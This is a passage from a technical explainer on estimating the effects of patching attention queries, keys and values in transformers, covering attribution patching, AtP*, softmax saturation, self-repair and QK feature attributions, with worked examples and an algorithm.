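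Trained models reach this region. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) trained a one-layer, one-head model on a task that depends on a trigger token. At every position without a trigger, the head put nearly all its attention on position 1, with negligible variation across 1,000 test examples. Replacing the softmax with a ReLU, which does not force the weights to sum to 1, gave similar accuracy without this pattern.

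A sink at the first token affects the key scores of other tokens. In the Mary sentence, the k edges from position 1 score zero under either estimate, as its v edges do. The other positions have small weights at any destination where the sink receives nearly all the attention. As with k_2 in the table, if corrupting one of their keys pulled attention away from the sink, the plain estimate would be much too close to zero.

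How much a small attention weight rises depends on the replacement key. To raise a weight from 0.01 to one half, the score must increase by ln 99, or about 4.6, and the key from a given second prompt may not increase it that much. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared ordinary patches, which copy a whole internal state from a second prompt, with patches along a direction trained to push the answer toward the second prompt's answer. The trained patches had larger effects at most sites inside the network, including sites where the ordinary patch had no significant effect, and they acted mostly through attention. A recomputed key score near zero therefore applies only to the key from the second prompt, and a different replacement could still redirect the head.

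### The repair in AtP*

Kramár and colleagues described this failure and a remedy for it in 2024. Their method, AtP*, scores single components, treating the query, key, value and output of each head at each token position as separate nodes. Haklay and colleagues later applied the same recomputation to attention edges.

Kramár and colleagues looked for false negatives in ordinary attribution patching, which are nodes with a large true effect but a low estimated rank. They compared its ranking of nodes with the ranking by exact activation patching. One test used Pythia-12B, the largest model in their experiments, on a prompt that names Barcelona and asks for its country. The corrupted prompt names Beijing, and the metric was the negative log-probability of "Spain".

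Ordinary attribution patching produced many pronounced false negatives, especially among keys and queries. For each of these nodes, Kramár and colleagues recorded the largest change that the patch caused in any attention weight, and many of the false negatives had large changes. This is consistent with saturation, since a patch can change a weight a lot and still get a low estimate if the clean weight lies on a flat part of the softmax.

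AtP* recomputes the attention weights using the corrupted key. It then multiplies the change in each weight by the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight and adds up the products. This replaces the linear approximation of the softmax with an exact calculation but keeps the linear approximation for everything after it. For a single destination, the result equals the recomputed edge score above, and AtP* adds these results over all destinations that use the key. An appendix to the paper gives the closed form in another notation. Using the closed form avoids computing a separate softmax for every key. Correcting all keys and queries takes less compute than two forward passes.

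On the Barcelona prompt, the recomputation greatly reduced false negatives and brought the estimated ranks of the missed keys and queries closer to their true ranks. The recomputation accounted for most of the improvement from ordinary attribution patching to AtP*. The other change in AtP*, GradDrop, deals with effects that cancel. Kramár and colleagues present this comparison as plots of true against estimated rank and do not count the recovered nodes.

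They also measured how many forward passes it takes to find the nodes with the largest effects by working down each method's ranking and checking each node with exact patching. This measure reflects their view that false negatives are worse than false positives. A researcher will find out that an overrated key has little effect as soon as they patch it, but will have to patch nearly every node to reach an important key ranked near the bottom.

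Kramár and colleagues tested Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. For attention, they used a single prompt pair like the Mary sentence, a random pair of text fragments, and 120 prompt pairs made from six names. Attribution patching did only somewhat worse on the random pair, which suggests that it does not depend on carefully matched prompts. It also did well on the 120 pairs, especially with the recomputed softmax. Kramár and colleagues recommend this correction alone for attention nodes over many prompts, and the full AtP* for a single prompt pair. They recommend ordinary attribution patching for MLP neurons over many prompts, because the values they patch there do not feed directly into a nonlinear function.

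Kramár and colleagues tested how well the estimates rank effects but not how close they come to the true effects in size, so their results support using the correction to find important keys more than using its scores as measurements. They tested few kinds of prompt, all on one family of models. AtP* did notably worse on the 120 name prompts when they patched clean vectors into the corrupted run, and they had no satisfactory explanation. Haklay and colleagues patch corrupted vectors into the clean run, the direction in which AtP* did better.

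### Keys that recomputation still misses

A key can also get a low score because another position holds the same information. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) calls this attention self-repair. In the paper's example, a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Removing the first position's attention score shifts its weight to the second position, so the output stays at 1. The output changes only when both positions' attention scores are removed.

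Patching one key can change its attention weight a lot and still have little effect on the head's output. The output changes by (a* − a)(v_t' − r), and v_t' − r is close to zero when the other attended positions hold nearly the same value. Even if the values differ, the metric barely changes as long as they have the same effect on it. In this case, called self-repair, the exact effect of patching one key is small, so neither recomputing the softmax nor running a full activation patch can raise the score. Under saturation, the exact effect is large and only the plain gradient is small.

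Edin and colleagues looked for such cases among the most influential 1% of attention weights. They counted a case when at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and made nearly equal contributions to the answer. Every input contained some, and the average number per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

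Edin and colleagues flatten the softmax during the backward pass by dividing the scores by a temperature of 2. This also weakens saturation. In the example head, the weight would fall from 0.98 to 0.83, and a(1 − a) would rise from 0.02 to 0.14. But the altered gradient is meant to approximate the effect of changing several attention scores at once, and they acknowledge that whether this is desirable depends on the causal question. A k edge stands for one key used at one destination, so the edge's score should estimate the effect of that single patch. The flattened softmax suits a search for groups of keys that can replace one another.

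Their full method also changes the gradients at normalisation steps and at multiplications. When they removed one change at a time, in tests on which input tokens matter, removing the flattened softmax usually worsened the results less than removing either of the others. The full method's strong results are therefore weak evidence about the softmax change in particular.

Another response to saturation is to average the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted runs, a technique called integrated gradients. *EAP-GP* (2025) argues that a straight path between the two runs can still pass through saturated regions, and replaces it with a path that adapts to the gradients. Its results declined beyond about five steps. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a single attention weight. It scales all of a head's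 scores up from zero to their actual values in 64 steps and divides the resulting weight among the components that contributed to the scores.

For a single key patch, the closed form gives the exact change in attention weight, a* − a, in one step. Multiplying δ by the average slope of the weight between the old and new scores gives the same value, so the averaging is not needed to handle the softmax. Averaging is useful when several components contribute to one score change and a researcher wants to divide the effect among them. It can also reduce errors that arise after the head.

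In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) conclude that most of the error in attribution patching comes from the network downstream of the patched component. They class AtP* as an incomplete correction because it addresses only local curvature. Their evidence comes largely from MLP neurons, where the curvature of the metric was 2 to 66 times larger than that of the neuron's own activation function and had almost no correlation with it (r = 0.04). They leave AtP* out of their comparison of methods because it scores components of a different size. In their attention experiments they patch whole heads, whose outputs come after the softmax that a key patch changes, so they have not shown that recomputing this softmax brings little benefit for keys.

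Their finding does apply to the part of the calculation that remains linear. In the saturated example, the head's output changes by (−0.36, 0.09) in the plain estimate and by (−2.59, 0.65) when the patch is recomputed. The recomputed change is correct for the head, but it is about seven times as long, and the estimate still uses g_t, the slope at the clean output, to predict how every later layer responds to it.

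## The effect of patching a query vector

Replacing the query q_t changes every score at destination t, from s_t1 to s_tt, whereas replacing one key changes only one of them. These scores form one row of the head's attention matrix. The values stay as they were in the clean run, as in a key patch, and the head's outputs at other positions don't change.

The effect of patching a key or value can be split by destination position. A patched query affects only one destination, and its effect depends on how all the scores in that destination's row change relative to one another. A method can treat the new query as a single change to the row or as a separate change for each source position, and the two choices can give very different results. Kramár and colleagues used a single change for AtP*, while Haklay and colleagues used separate changes for their attention edges.

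### Whole-row and single-score patches

The whole-row patch uses the corrupted query q_t* against all the clean keys. The score at each position j from 1 to t moves by

δ_j = (q_t* − q_t)·k_j / √d

and the weights become a_tj e^δ_j / D, where D is the sum of a_ti e^δ_i over all positions i. The weighted mean of the values, o_t, then changes by

o_t* − o_t = (1/D) Σ_j a_tj (e^δ_j − 1)(v_j − o_t)

An ordinary activation patch of q_t has exactly this effect on the head. To estimate the effect on the metric, Kramár and colleagues combine the corrupted run's queries with the clean run's keys, then treat the changed attention weights as they do for a key patch. Doing this for all queries together takes about as much compute as the attention computation in one forward pass. The method gives one score per query, or 14 per head on the Mary sentence.

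The single-score patch uses q_t* only against the key at t'. Equation 6 in the paper by Haklay and colleagues applies the softmax to the row

q_t·k_1, …, q_t*·k_t', …, q_t·k_t

after dividing by √d. Only the score at t' moves, by δ_t', so the closed form for one changed score applies here as it does to a key patch. On the Mary sentence this gives 105 query scores per head, one for every pair of positions.

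This reading rests on the printed equation, which is the same in Haklay and colleagues' February 2025 preprint and in the published version. The sentence introducing it mentions only patching q_t, which would fit either a single-score or a whole-row patch. The graph's structure supports the single-score reading, because a head has a separate query edge for each source position, and a whole-row patch would give all the query edges into t the same score.

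Overwriting q_t cannot change only one attention score, because the head would have to use the new query for one key and the old query for the rest. To measure the exact effect of changing one score, a researcher has to change that score directly, just before the softmax. The q edge from t' to t therefore measures how much it matters that the new query matches the key at t' better or worse than the old query did, even though the replaced vector is at t. The k edge between the same two positions changes the same score by a different amount.

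A query edge can therefore have a nonzero score even when its source position is identical in both runs. In the Mary sentence, "When" at position 1 is the same in both runs, so its k and v edges always score zero. The query at the final "to" differs, so the q edge from position 1 to position 14 can have a nonzero score if the corrupted query moves attention toward or away from "When".

If the query is the same in both runs, neither patch has an effect. Kramár and colleagues point out that this can happen when the prompts differ only at other positions, and they score the head's output as a separate node partly to cover such cases. In the Greater-Than task, the clean prompt might give the starting year as 1741 and the corrupted one as 1701. The prompts then share their first seven tokens, so 28 of the 78 query edges in each head, those into positions 1 to 7, score zero.

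### The query patch in the example head

In the example head, the clean query at position 3 is (1, 0). Suppose the corrupted query is (1, 1). Every key has ln 2 as its second coordinate, so the corrupted query adds ln 2 to every score, raising the scores from ln 2, 0 and 0 to 2 ln 2, ln 2 and ln 2. Their exponentials are 4, 2 and 2, which give the same weights as before, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The whole-row patch therefore leaves the head's output unchanged and scores zero.

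Patching a single attention score does change the output. Raising only the score at position 1 by ln 2 doubles its exponential from 2 to 4 while the others stay at 1, so its weight rises from 0.5 to 0.667. The output then includes more of v_1, which favours the right answer, and the edge score is +0.833. Raising only the score at position 2 gives an edge score of −0.700, and raising only the score at position 3 gives −0.300. The three edge scores add up to −0.167.

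A corrupted query of (2, 0) instead raises the score at position 1 by ln 2 and leaves the other two scores at zero, so patching the whole row is the same as patching only the score at position 1.

| Corrupted query | Whole-row score | Edge from 1 | Edge from 2 | Edge from 3 | Sum of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | +0.833 | −0.700 | −0.300 | −0.167 |
| (2, 0) | +0.833 | +0.833 | 0 | 0 | +0.833 |

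The edge from position 1 has the same score in both rows, so a researcher could not tell from that score alone whether a query redirects the head's attention or leaves it unchanged.

### Why a common shift has no effect

If every score in a row rises by c, each exponential and their sum grow by the same factor, e^c, which cancels when the softmax divides one by the other. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states as a theorem that attention depends only on the differences between scores. Patching a single score turns a shift that all positions share into a difference between that score's position and the rest.

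The plain gradient estimate shows how the separate effects cancel. Let m_j be the dot product of W_O v_j with g_t, which measures how far the value at position j favours the right answer, and let m̄ be the attention-weighted mean of these numbers. The first-order score of the query edge from position j then has the same form as for a key patch:

a_tj δ_j (m_j − m̄)

Summing the first-order edge scores over j gives the plain gradient estimate for the whole query. This sum is the attention-weighted covariance between the score changes and the values' contributions to the metric, so a new query matters, to first order, if it raises scores more at positions that favour one answer than at other positions. If all the δ_j are equal, the covariance is zero. In the example head with q_3* = (1, 1), the first-order edge scores are 1.25 ln 2, −0.875 ln 2 and −0.375 ln 2, or about 0.866, −0.607 and −0.260,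 and they sum to exactly zero.

The recomputed scores do not add up to zero because each single-score patch normalises the row separately. A patch at position j alone multiplies the softmax's denominator by D_j = 1 + a_tj(e^δ_j − 1), while patching the whole row multiplies it by D. The whole-row score is the sum of the edge scores, each multiplied by D_j/D. In the example, D is 2, D_1 is 1.5, and D_2 and D_3 are both 1.25. The weighted terms are 0.625, −0.4375 and −0.1875, which again add up to zero. A program that has computed the query edges can therefore recover the whole-row score with very little extra computation.

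Many models, including GPT-2, add a learned bias b_k to every key. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) shows that the same cancellation removes this bias's effect on attention, because the bias adds the same number, q_t·b_k, to every score in a row. The bias also cancels in the k edges, since the clean and corrupted keys both contain it. In a query edge, however, δ includes the term (q_t* − q_t)·b_k / √d. Changing b_k would therefore change the scores of the model's query edges without changing any of its outputs.

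In the example head, the second coordinate of the keys acts as such a bias. Setting it to zero at all three positions does not change any attention weight, for any query. With q_3* = (1, 1), all three query edges would then score zero instead of +0.833, −0.700 and −0.300. The scores therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of how to parameterize the head, which is a serious drawback in a method that ranks edges by the size of their scores.

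One remedy would be to subtract the mean of the δ_j from each of them before computing the edge scores. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (Lee, 2026) centres each row of attention scores in this way, so that it sums to zero, to compare scores across models. Centring the δ_j gives zero for all three edges when the corrupted query is (1, 1). When it is (2, 0), the edges score 0.568, 0.190 and 0.082. Their sum, about 0.84, is close to the whole-row score of 0.833, but positions 2 and 3 now receive some of the credit although their scores did not change. Subtracting the attention-weighted mean instead would divide the credit differently. The equation in Haklay and colleagues includes no centring.

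How often this matters depends on how much of a typical query change raises or lowers all scores together. This can't be determined from the tests by Kramár and colleagues, which compare whole-row scores with whole-query patches, so their evidence that recomputing the softmax recovers missed queries applies to the whole-row patch.

### When the edges understate the query

Attention self-repair can cause the opposite error. When two positions hold the same information, lowering the score of one only moves attention to the other, but a new query can lower both scores at once.

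An attention head with weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and one-number values of 1, 1 and 0 has an output of 0.98. If a corrupted query lowers each of the first two scores by ln 49 and leaves the third unchanged, the weights become 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the output falls by 0.48 to 0.5. Lowering only one of the two scores reduces the output by about 0.0185, so the two single-score patches together account for only 0.037 of the 0.48 fall. Patching one score at a time therefore makes every query edge look unimportant, although patching the whole query cuts the output by about half.

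The flattened softmax of Edin and colleagues only approximates the effect of changing several attention scores together. For a query, the whole-row patch changes all the scores in one row at once and computes the exact effect on the head. Anyone who uses single-score edges can also compute the whole-row score and look for large differences between the two.

### Changing the query and the key together

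Both query patches use clean keys, and the key patch uses a clean query. In the corrupted run, both vectors differ from their clean versions. The resulting change in one score has three parts:

(q*·k* − q·k)/√d = [(q* − q)·k + q·(k* − k) + (q* − q)·(k* − k)]/√d

The q edge includes the first part, and the k edge includes the second. Neither includes the third part, the cross term, which comes from the query and key changing together.

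The cross term can account for the whole effect of patching a key and a query together. In the example head, let the corrupted key at position 1 be (ln 2, 3 ln 2) and the corrupted query be (1, 1). Patching the key alone changes no attention score, because the clean query's second coordinate is zero. Patching the whole query alone adds ln 2 to every attention score, which leaves the weights unchanged. Each patch therefore scores zero on its own. With both patches, the attention scores are 4 ln 2, ln 2 and ln 2, and the weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The head's output moves from (2, 0.5) to (3.2, 0.2), which gives the joint patch a score of +1.5.

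The cross term can also cancel large query and key effects. Suppose a head attends to a position when the key there represents the same name as the query, and the corrupted prompt replaces "Mary" with "Jane" in both places. Let the query and key for "Mary" both be (c, 0) and those for "Jane" both be (0, c). Before division by √d, the clean score is c². Replacing only the query or only the key reduces it to zero, because the names no longer match. Replacing both restores the match and the score of c². The q and k parts are each −c², and the cross term is +2c². The query and key edges can therefore both score highly even when the head's attention pattern is the same in both runs.

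These scores correctly describe the effect of each patch by itself. In the name-matching case, they show that the head depends on the query and key matching. They would be misleading only if used to explain how the two runs differ, since the attention is the same in both.

To include every cross term, a program can apply the corrupted run's attention weights at t to the clean values. Those weights already reflect the corrupted query and all the corrupted keys, so the calculation needs no extra run of the model. It gives the joint effect of the new attention pattern but does not divide that effect between the query and the keys.

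Such interactions also affect methods that patch many components at once. Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with several methods based on the assumption that the effect of patching a set of nodes is roughly the sum of their separate effects. One method patches random subsets of nodes and estimates each node's effect as the difference between the average effect of the subsets that contain it and the average effect of those that don't. This estimate is unbiased if there are no interactions. Under a simple model of interactions, it has a small bias proportional to the probability of including each node.

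### Explaining attention scores by pairs of features

Query and key edges show how the metric changes when a query or key vector comes from another prompt, but not what information in those vectors produced the attention score. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) addresses this with QK attributions, which divide a single attention score among pairs of features.

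They train sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few active features, on the residual stream at each layer. The vector at the query position then equals a sum of feature vectors, a bias and an error term, and so does the vector at the key position. Since the score is a dot product of linear functions of these two vectors, it expands into one term for every pair:

s_tj = Σ_a Σ_b (W_Q f_a)·(W_K f_b) / √d

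Here f_a stands for each part of the vector at t and f_b for each part of the vector at j, while W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys. The terms add up to the score. If a normalisation step comes first, Kamath and colleagues replace it with a linear approximation. Rotary position embeddings, which make the query and key matrices depend on position, require a further adjustment.

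The method needs no second prompt, and it shows interactions between the query and the key as pairs of features. In one test, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku is given a text about "Aunt Mary Sue" that ends in "Aunt Mary", and it completes the name with "Sue". "Mary" features in the query, paired with "token after 'Mary'" features in the key, contribute to the attention scores of the relevant heads. Features for the name of an aunt or uncle, present in both the query and the key, contribute separately. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with the aunt-or-uncle feature, contribute little. A query edge would combine all of these contributions into one number.

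A large term in the score may not affect the answer, so Kamath and colleagues tested some of their explanations by intervening on the model. When asked whether a banana is yellow, the model answers "Yes". Some heads attend from the colour word to "banana" when the colour fits, and others do so when it does not. The researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of these heads. Attention to "banana" fell in the first group of heads and rose in the second, and the answer changed to "No". Like a whole-row patch, this intervention changes the query used with every key, but it replaces only selected features.

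Another test used a text in which the model has to repeat the name "Sally" after "Aunt". Removing the key-side feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from "Sally" made the model predict generic aunt names, but only when the researchers intervened on roughly 3–10% of the heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when the attention patterns of all other heads were held fixed. The researchers attribute this difference to later heads compensating for the change. Patching the query or key of a single head could therefore understate the importance of a feature that many heads use.

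QK attributions explain scores, but the attention weight at one position also depends on the scores at all the others, a limit that Kamath and colleagues acknowledge. Their method gives both positive and negative terms for every position, but they still have to find important inhibitory effects by hand. A query feature paired with a constant part of the keys can be one of the largest terms and still have no effect, because it adds the same amount to the score at every position and attention weights are invariant to such shifts. A constant part of the query paired with a key feature can matter, because the feature may be present at only some positions. In the "Mary Sue" example, such a pair appears to give the heads a general tendency to attend to names.

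*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) computes scores for pairs of features from the model's weights, without a prompt. Raw scores cannot show which key feature would receive the most attention, so it applies a softmax across all the key features for each query feature. This accounts for competition between features, but in a real prompt positions compete for attention, and each position has many active features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds interacting query and key features without using autoencoders or training any additional model. That could help where the error term is large. In a multiple-choice example, error terms prevented Kamath and colleagues from tracing how the model had identified the correct option.

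Draye and colleagues studied how a model trained to have sparse attention responds to a prompt about the opposite of "large". Five key–query pairs in late layers carried 80% of the total absolute attribution from the "large" features to the answer "small". Features at the last token mainly determined the queries, while features for "opposite" and "large" determined the keys. This only partly agrees with Kamath and colleagues' analysis of a similar French prompt, although Draye and colleagues regard the results as agreeing. In Kamath and colleagues' analysis, which used Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "opposite" features acted through the query, and suppressing them in the query made the model predict "petit" ("small") and its synonyms instead of "grand" ("big").

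## From a changed head output to an edge score

The value, key and query patches each give a new head output z_t*. To turn the change into a score, Haklay and colleagues use the same formula for all three:

score = (z_t* − z_t)·g_t

where g_t is the gradient of the metric M with respect to z_t. The score estimates how much M would change if the head produced z_t* at position t and the later layers continued from there. It has the units of the metric, so with a logit difference a score of −0.833 predicts that the right answer loses 0.833 logits relative to the wrong one.

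### What the gradient at the head's output contains

The head adds z_t to the residual stream, so a small change in z_t can affect M through every route from the stream at position t to the logits. Kramár and colleagues write the gradient as a sum over these routes, grouped by the later layers they pass through. A head followed by three layers has 2³ = 8 such groups, including the direct route, which bypasses all later layers.

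On the Mary sentence, M depends only on the logits at position 14. A change at position 10 can therefore affect M only if a later attention head carries it to position 14. The last layer has no later heads, so g_t is zero there at positions 1 to 13. Each head in that layer has 315 attention edges, and only the 42 that end at position 14 can have a nonzero score.

All the heads in a layer add their outputs to the stream at the same point, so they share one gradient vector per position. For the Mary sentence in GPT-2 small, 168 gradient vectors are enough to score the outputs of 144 heads at 14 positions.

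Because g_t combines all the later routes, an edge score does not show which of them mattered. A high score for the value edge from "Mary" to the second "John" means that later layers depend on what the head wrote at "John". A researcher has to look at the scores of the links that leave the head's node at that position to find out which components read it.

### The run and the sign

The patch starts from the clean run, so the program also takes the gradient there. Scoring attention edges in the opposite direction, as in Nanda's original version, means swapping the two runs throughout, so the value formula would use the attention weight from the corrupted run.

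The direction also reverses the usual sign. An edge that supports the right answer has a negative score here but would normally have a positive one in Nanda's direction, because restoring the clean vector raises M.

The choice of metric can also reverse the sign. Kramár and colleagues use the negative log-probability of the right token, which rises when a patch makes that token less likely. For the WinoBias test, Haklay and colleagues subtract the logit of the wrong profession from the logit of the right one, and they keep only prompts on which the model gives the wrong, stereotyped answer. M is therefore negative on the clean run, and an edge that supports the stereotype has a positive score.

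### The algorithm

The program can work with the head's short vectors throughout, without computing z_t*. Let p_t = W_Oᵀ g_t, which has 64 entries in GPT-2 small. For any change u in the weighted mean of the values, (W_O u)·g_t = u·p_t. So p_t is the gradient of M with respect to o_t, the head's output before W_O, and an ordinary backward pass already computes it.

For one pair of prompts, the steps are:

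1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save every head's queries, keys and values, q_j*, k_j* and v_j*.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save q_j, k_j, v_j and the attention weights a_tj.
3. Run one backward pass from M through the clean run and save p_t for every head and position.
4. For each head, compute m_tj = p_t·v_j for every source j up to t, and the attention-weighted mean m̄_t = Σ_j a_tj m_tj.
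5. Fill three tables per head, each with one row per destination t and one column per source j.

The entries of the three tables are:

V_tj = a_tj p_t·(v_j* − v_j)

K_tj = F(a_tj, δ_tj) (m_tj − m̄_t), with δ_tj = q_t·(k_j* − k_j) / √d

Q_tj = F(a_tj, δ_tj) (m_tj − m̄_t), with δ_tj = (q_t* − q_t)·k_j / √d

The key and query tables share the fraction that came out of the key patch:

F(a, δ) = a(e^δ − 1) / (1 + a(e^δ − 1))

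The query table follows the single-score patch in Haklay and colleagues' equation. If a program patches whole rows, it instead stores one query score per destination.

In the example head, W_O is the identity matrix, so p_3 is the same as the gradient, (1, −1). Suppose the corrupted run has v_1 = (0, 0), k_1 = (0, ln 2) and q_3 = (1, 1), and is otherwise the same as the clean run. The mean m̄_3 is 1.5, and row 3 of each table is:

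| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight a_3j | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| m_3j | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| m_3j − m̄_3 | 2.5 | −3.5 | −1.5 |
| Value edge | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Key edge | −0.833 | 0 | 0 |
| Query edge | +0.833 | −0.700 | −0.300 |

The nine edge scores add up to −3, but replacing the head's whole output at position 3 with the corrupted run's output gives a score of −2.167. In the corrupted run, all three attention weights are 1/3 and the output is (0, 0.667), so the replacement changes the head's output by (−2, 0.167).

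The totals differ because the patches interact. If Δa_tj and Δv_j are the changes in a weight and a value between the two runs, the weighted mean of the values changes by

Σ_j a_tj Δv_j + Σ_j Δa_tj v_j + Σ_j Δa_tj Δv_j

In the example, the changed value at its clean weight scores −2, and the changed attention pattern with clean values scores −0.833. The remaining sum, in which weights and values change together, scores +0.667. No single edge includes this sum, and the query edges also have the normalisation problem described in the previous section. Adding up the scores of the edges into a head's node therefore does not give the importance of the head's output.

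### Cost

A simple program would patch one key at a time and recompute the softmax at every destination. The row for destination t has t keys to patch, and each patch requires t new weights. Over all rows this comes to

T(T + 1)(2T + 1) / 6

weights per head, which grows as T³. The closed form needs only one evaluation of F for each pair of positions, or T(T + 1)/2 in total. On the Mary sentence this reduces 1,015 weights to 105 evaluations. The saving is a factor of (2T + 1)/3, which is about 10 at 14 tokens and 683 at 1,024 tokens.

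Kramár and colleagues describe the same reduction, from order T³ to order T² per head, in an appendix on AtP*. Their algorithm handles one query at a time. It takes the clean scores, the scores with each key patched, and the gradient of M with respect to each attention weight, and it returns one number per key:

[(a_tj* − a_tj) / (1 − a_tj)] (m_tj − m̄_t)

Here a_tj* is the weight after patching the key at j. Substituting the closed form for this weight shows that the term in square brackets equals F.

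When attention is saturated, the exponential e^δ in this calculation can overflow, and subtracting a weight close to 1 from 1 loses most of the significant digits. Kramár and colleagues avoid both problems by working with the logarithms of the weights and of their odds, a/(1 − a). For the position with the highest score, they compute the odds directly from the other positions' scores.

Haklay and colleagues run Llama-3-8B in BF16, a 16-bit number format with only two to three significant digits, so a weight of 0.999 rounds to 1. Filling the tables from such rounded weights could make the key score badly wrong at saturated positions, where recomputing the softmax matters most. Doing this part of the calculation in 32-bit numbers avoids the problem and adds little overhead.

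On short prompts, the attention edges account for a small part of the computation. In GPT-2 small, the Mary sentence has 454,874 links within positions. Each requires a dot product of two vectors of 768 numbers, for a total of about 349 million multiplications. The dot products for the attention tables require about 4 million. Kramár and colleagues leave edges inside a head out of their compute estimates for edge attribution, noting that minor variations of the methods for single components can handle them.

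Storage becomes a problem on long prompts. At 1,024 tokens, the three tables for all 144 heads contain about 227 million numbers, which take up 0.9 gigabytes in 32-bit format. A researcher who wants only the strongest edges can process one head at a time and discard the weaker edges.

Haklay and colleagues recompute the softmax for attention edges but score links within a position with the ordinary EAP formula. For a link into a key or query, that formula's gradient passes through the head's softmax and so linearises it. If a head is saturated on "Mary", its key edge from position 2 to position 14 can score highly while the links from earlier components into that key all score close to zero. A circuit search could then find that the key matters but miss the components that produced it.

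Kramár and colleagues work out how much compute it would take to correct these links too. The program would have to recompute the attention weights separately for each earlier component's contribution to a key or query. For short prompts, this would multiply the compute for such links by (T + 1)/2, which is 7.5 for the Mary sentence.

### How the edge scores add up to component scores

A value's edge scores add up over destinations to its attribution patching score, and a key's edge scores add up to its AtP* score. Both results follow from the chain rule.

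For a value, the sum over destinations is

Σ_t V_tj = (v_j* − v_j)·Σ_t a_tj p_t, with t running from j to T

The weighted mean o_t includes the value v_j multiplied by a_tj, and p_t is the gradient of M with respect to o_t. By the chain rule, the full gradient of M with respect to v_j is Σ_t a_tj p_t. The right-hand side is the ordinary attribution patching score of v_j.

For a key, the AtP* score uses the gradient of M with respect to each attention weight. Since o_t = Σ_i a_ti v_i, the gradient with respect to a_ti is v_i·p_t. Patching the key at j changes the weights in row t by Δa_ti, which contributes

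Σ_i Δa_ti (v_i·p_t) = (o_t* − o_t)·p_t = (z_t* − z_t)·g_t = K_tj

to the AtP* score. The whole score is therefore exactly Σ_t K_tj, with t running from j to T.

By the same calculation, the AtP* score for a query equals the score of the whole-row patch. The sum of the single-score edges, Σ_j Q_tj, is generally different, as in the example head.

The edges that Kramár and colleagues list for a possible edge version of AtP* also fit the whole-row patch. Each query has one edge, to the head's output at the same position, and each key and value has an edge to the output at every position it can affect. On the Mary sentence, this gives 14 query edges, 105 key edges and 105 value edges per head. The total is 224, compared with 315 in Haklay and colleagues' graph.

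These sums can be used to test a program that computes edge scores. Each column of its value table should add up, within rounding error, to the change in that value multiplied by the gradient with respect to it. A key's AtP* score can be small even when some of its edges are important, because effects of opposite sign at different destinations cancel in the sum.

The effects of exact patches need not add up over source positions, just as they need not add up over destinations. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma et al., 2026) patched the values that chosen heads read from particular tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes images and text. The model had to name the letter inside a given shape in a strip of four panels. The researchers changed each head's output by Σ_j a_tj (v_j* − v_j) over the chosen source tokens, which is the value patch used here, and then ran the rest of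 the model.

They applied this patch to 16 heads at the last token of the prompt. In 87.5% of cases, patching the values from all previous tokens changed the answer to the letter in the panel indicated by the other run. Patching only the values from the word for the shape did so in 47.3% of cases, and patching only those from the question mark after it in 9.9%. No other single token exceeded 0.2%, so the separate rates add up to much less than the joint one. Part of this gap could arise because the rates count changed answers rather than changes in logits, and a patch's effect has to exceed a threshold before the answer changes.

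### Aligning the prompts

Each formula subtracts a clean vector from the corrupted vector at the same position, so both prompts need the same number of tokens, with corresponding words at each position. If the corrupted prompt had one extra token near the beginning, the program would compare "Mary" with the word before the corresponding name, and the shift would affect the scores of nearly every later edge. Haklay and colleagues' method handles datasets whose examples differ in length, but it combines scores after the program has computed them for each example, so the two prompts within an example must still align.

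Gandikota and colleagues strictly align their two prompts. The prompts have the same length, and their text differs only in the name of the shape, which is always a single token. The images also differ, but each takes up the same 576 positions.

### Mean activations instead of a second prompt

The replacement vector can also be an average over several prompts. For WinoBias, Haklay and colleagues average over 16 examples that cover all combinations of gender and stereotype in the test. They argue that any single second prompt would isolate only part of the mechanism by which the model links a pronoun to a profession. The formulas stay the same, with the mean query, key or value in place of q_j*, k_j* or v_j*.

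For values, the edge score computed with the mean replacement equals the average of the edge scores computed with each replacement separately, because V_tj is linear in v_j*. This is not true for keys. Suppose a position has an attention weight of 0.98 and two replacement keys change its attention score by +4.6 and −4.6. Their mean leaves the attention score unchanged, so the key's edge score is zero. Used separately, the two keys would change the weight by +0.02 and −0.65, an average fall of about 0.31.

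Kramár and colleagues expect their correction to work with mean replacements and even zero vectors, because AtP* also performed well on a random pair of prompts. They did not test either kind of replacement.

### Rotary position encoding

GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, so its queries and keys are ready to use as they are. Llama-3-8B and many other models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles that depend on its position. If R_t is the rotation at position t, the attention score is

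s_tj = (R_t q_t)·(R_j k_j) / √d

The program should therefore use rotated queries and keys in the formulas for δ. Values need no rotation. Gandikota and colleagues copy queries after their model has both rotated and normalised them.

When the prompts are aligned, copying a key before or after the rotation gives the same score, because both runs use the same R_j. The order matters when the patched key is a mean over examples in which the word appears at different positions. Averaging rotated keys would mix different rotations, so the program should average the keys first and then apply the rotation for the patched position.

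### Heads that share keys and values

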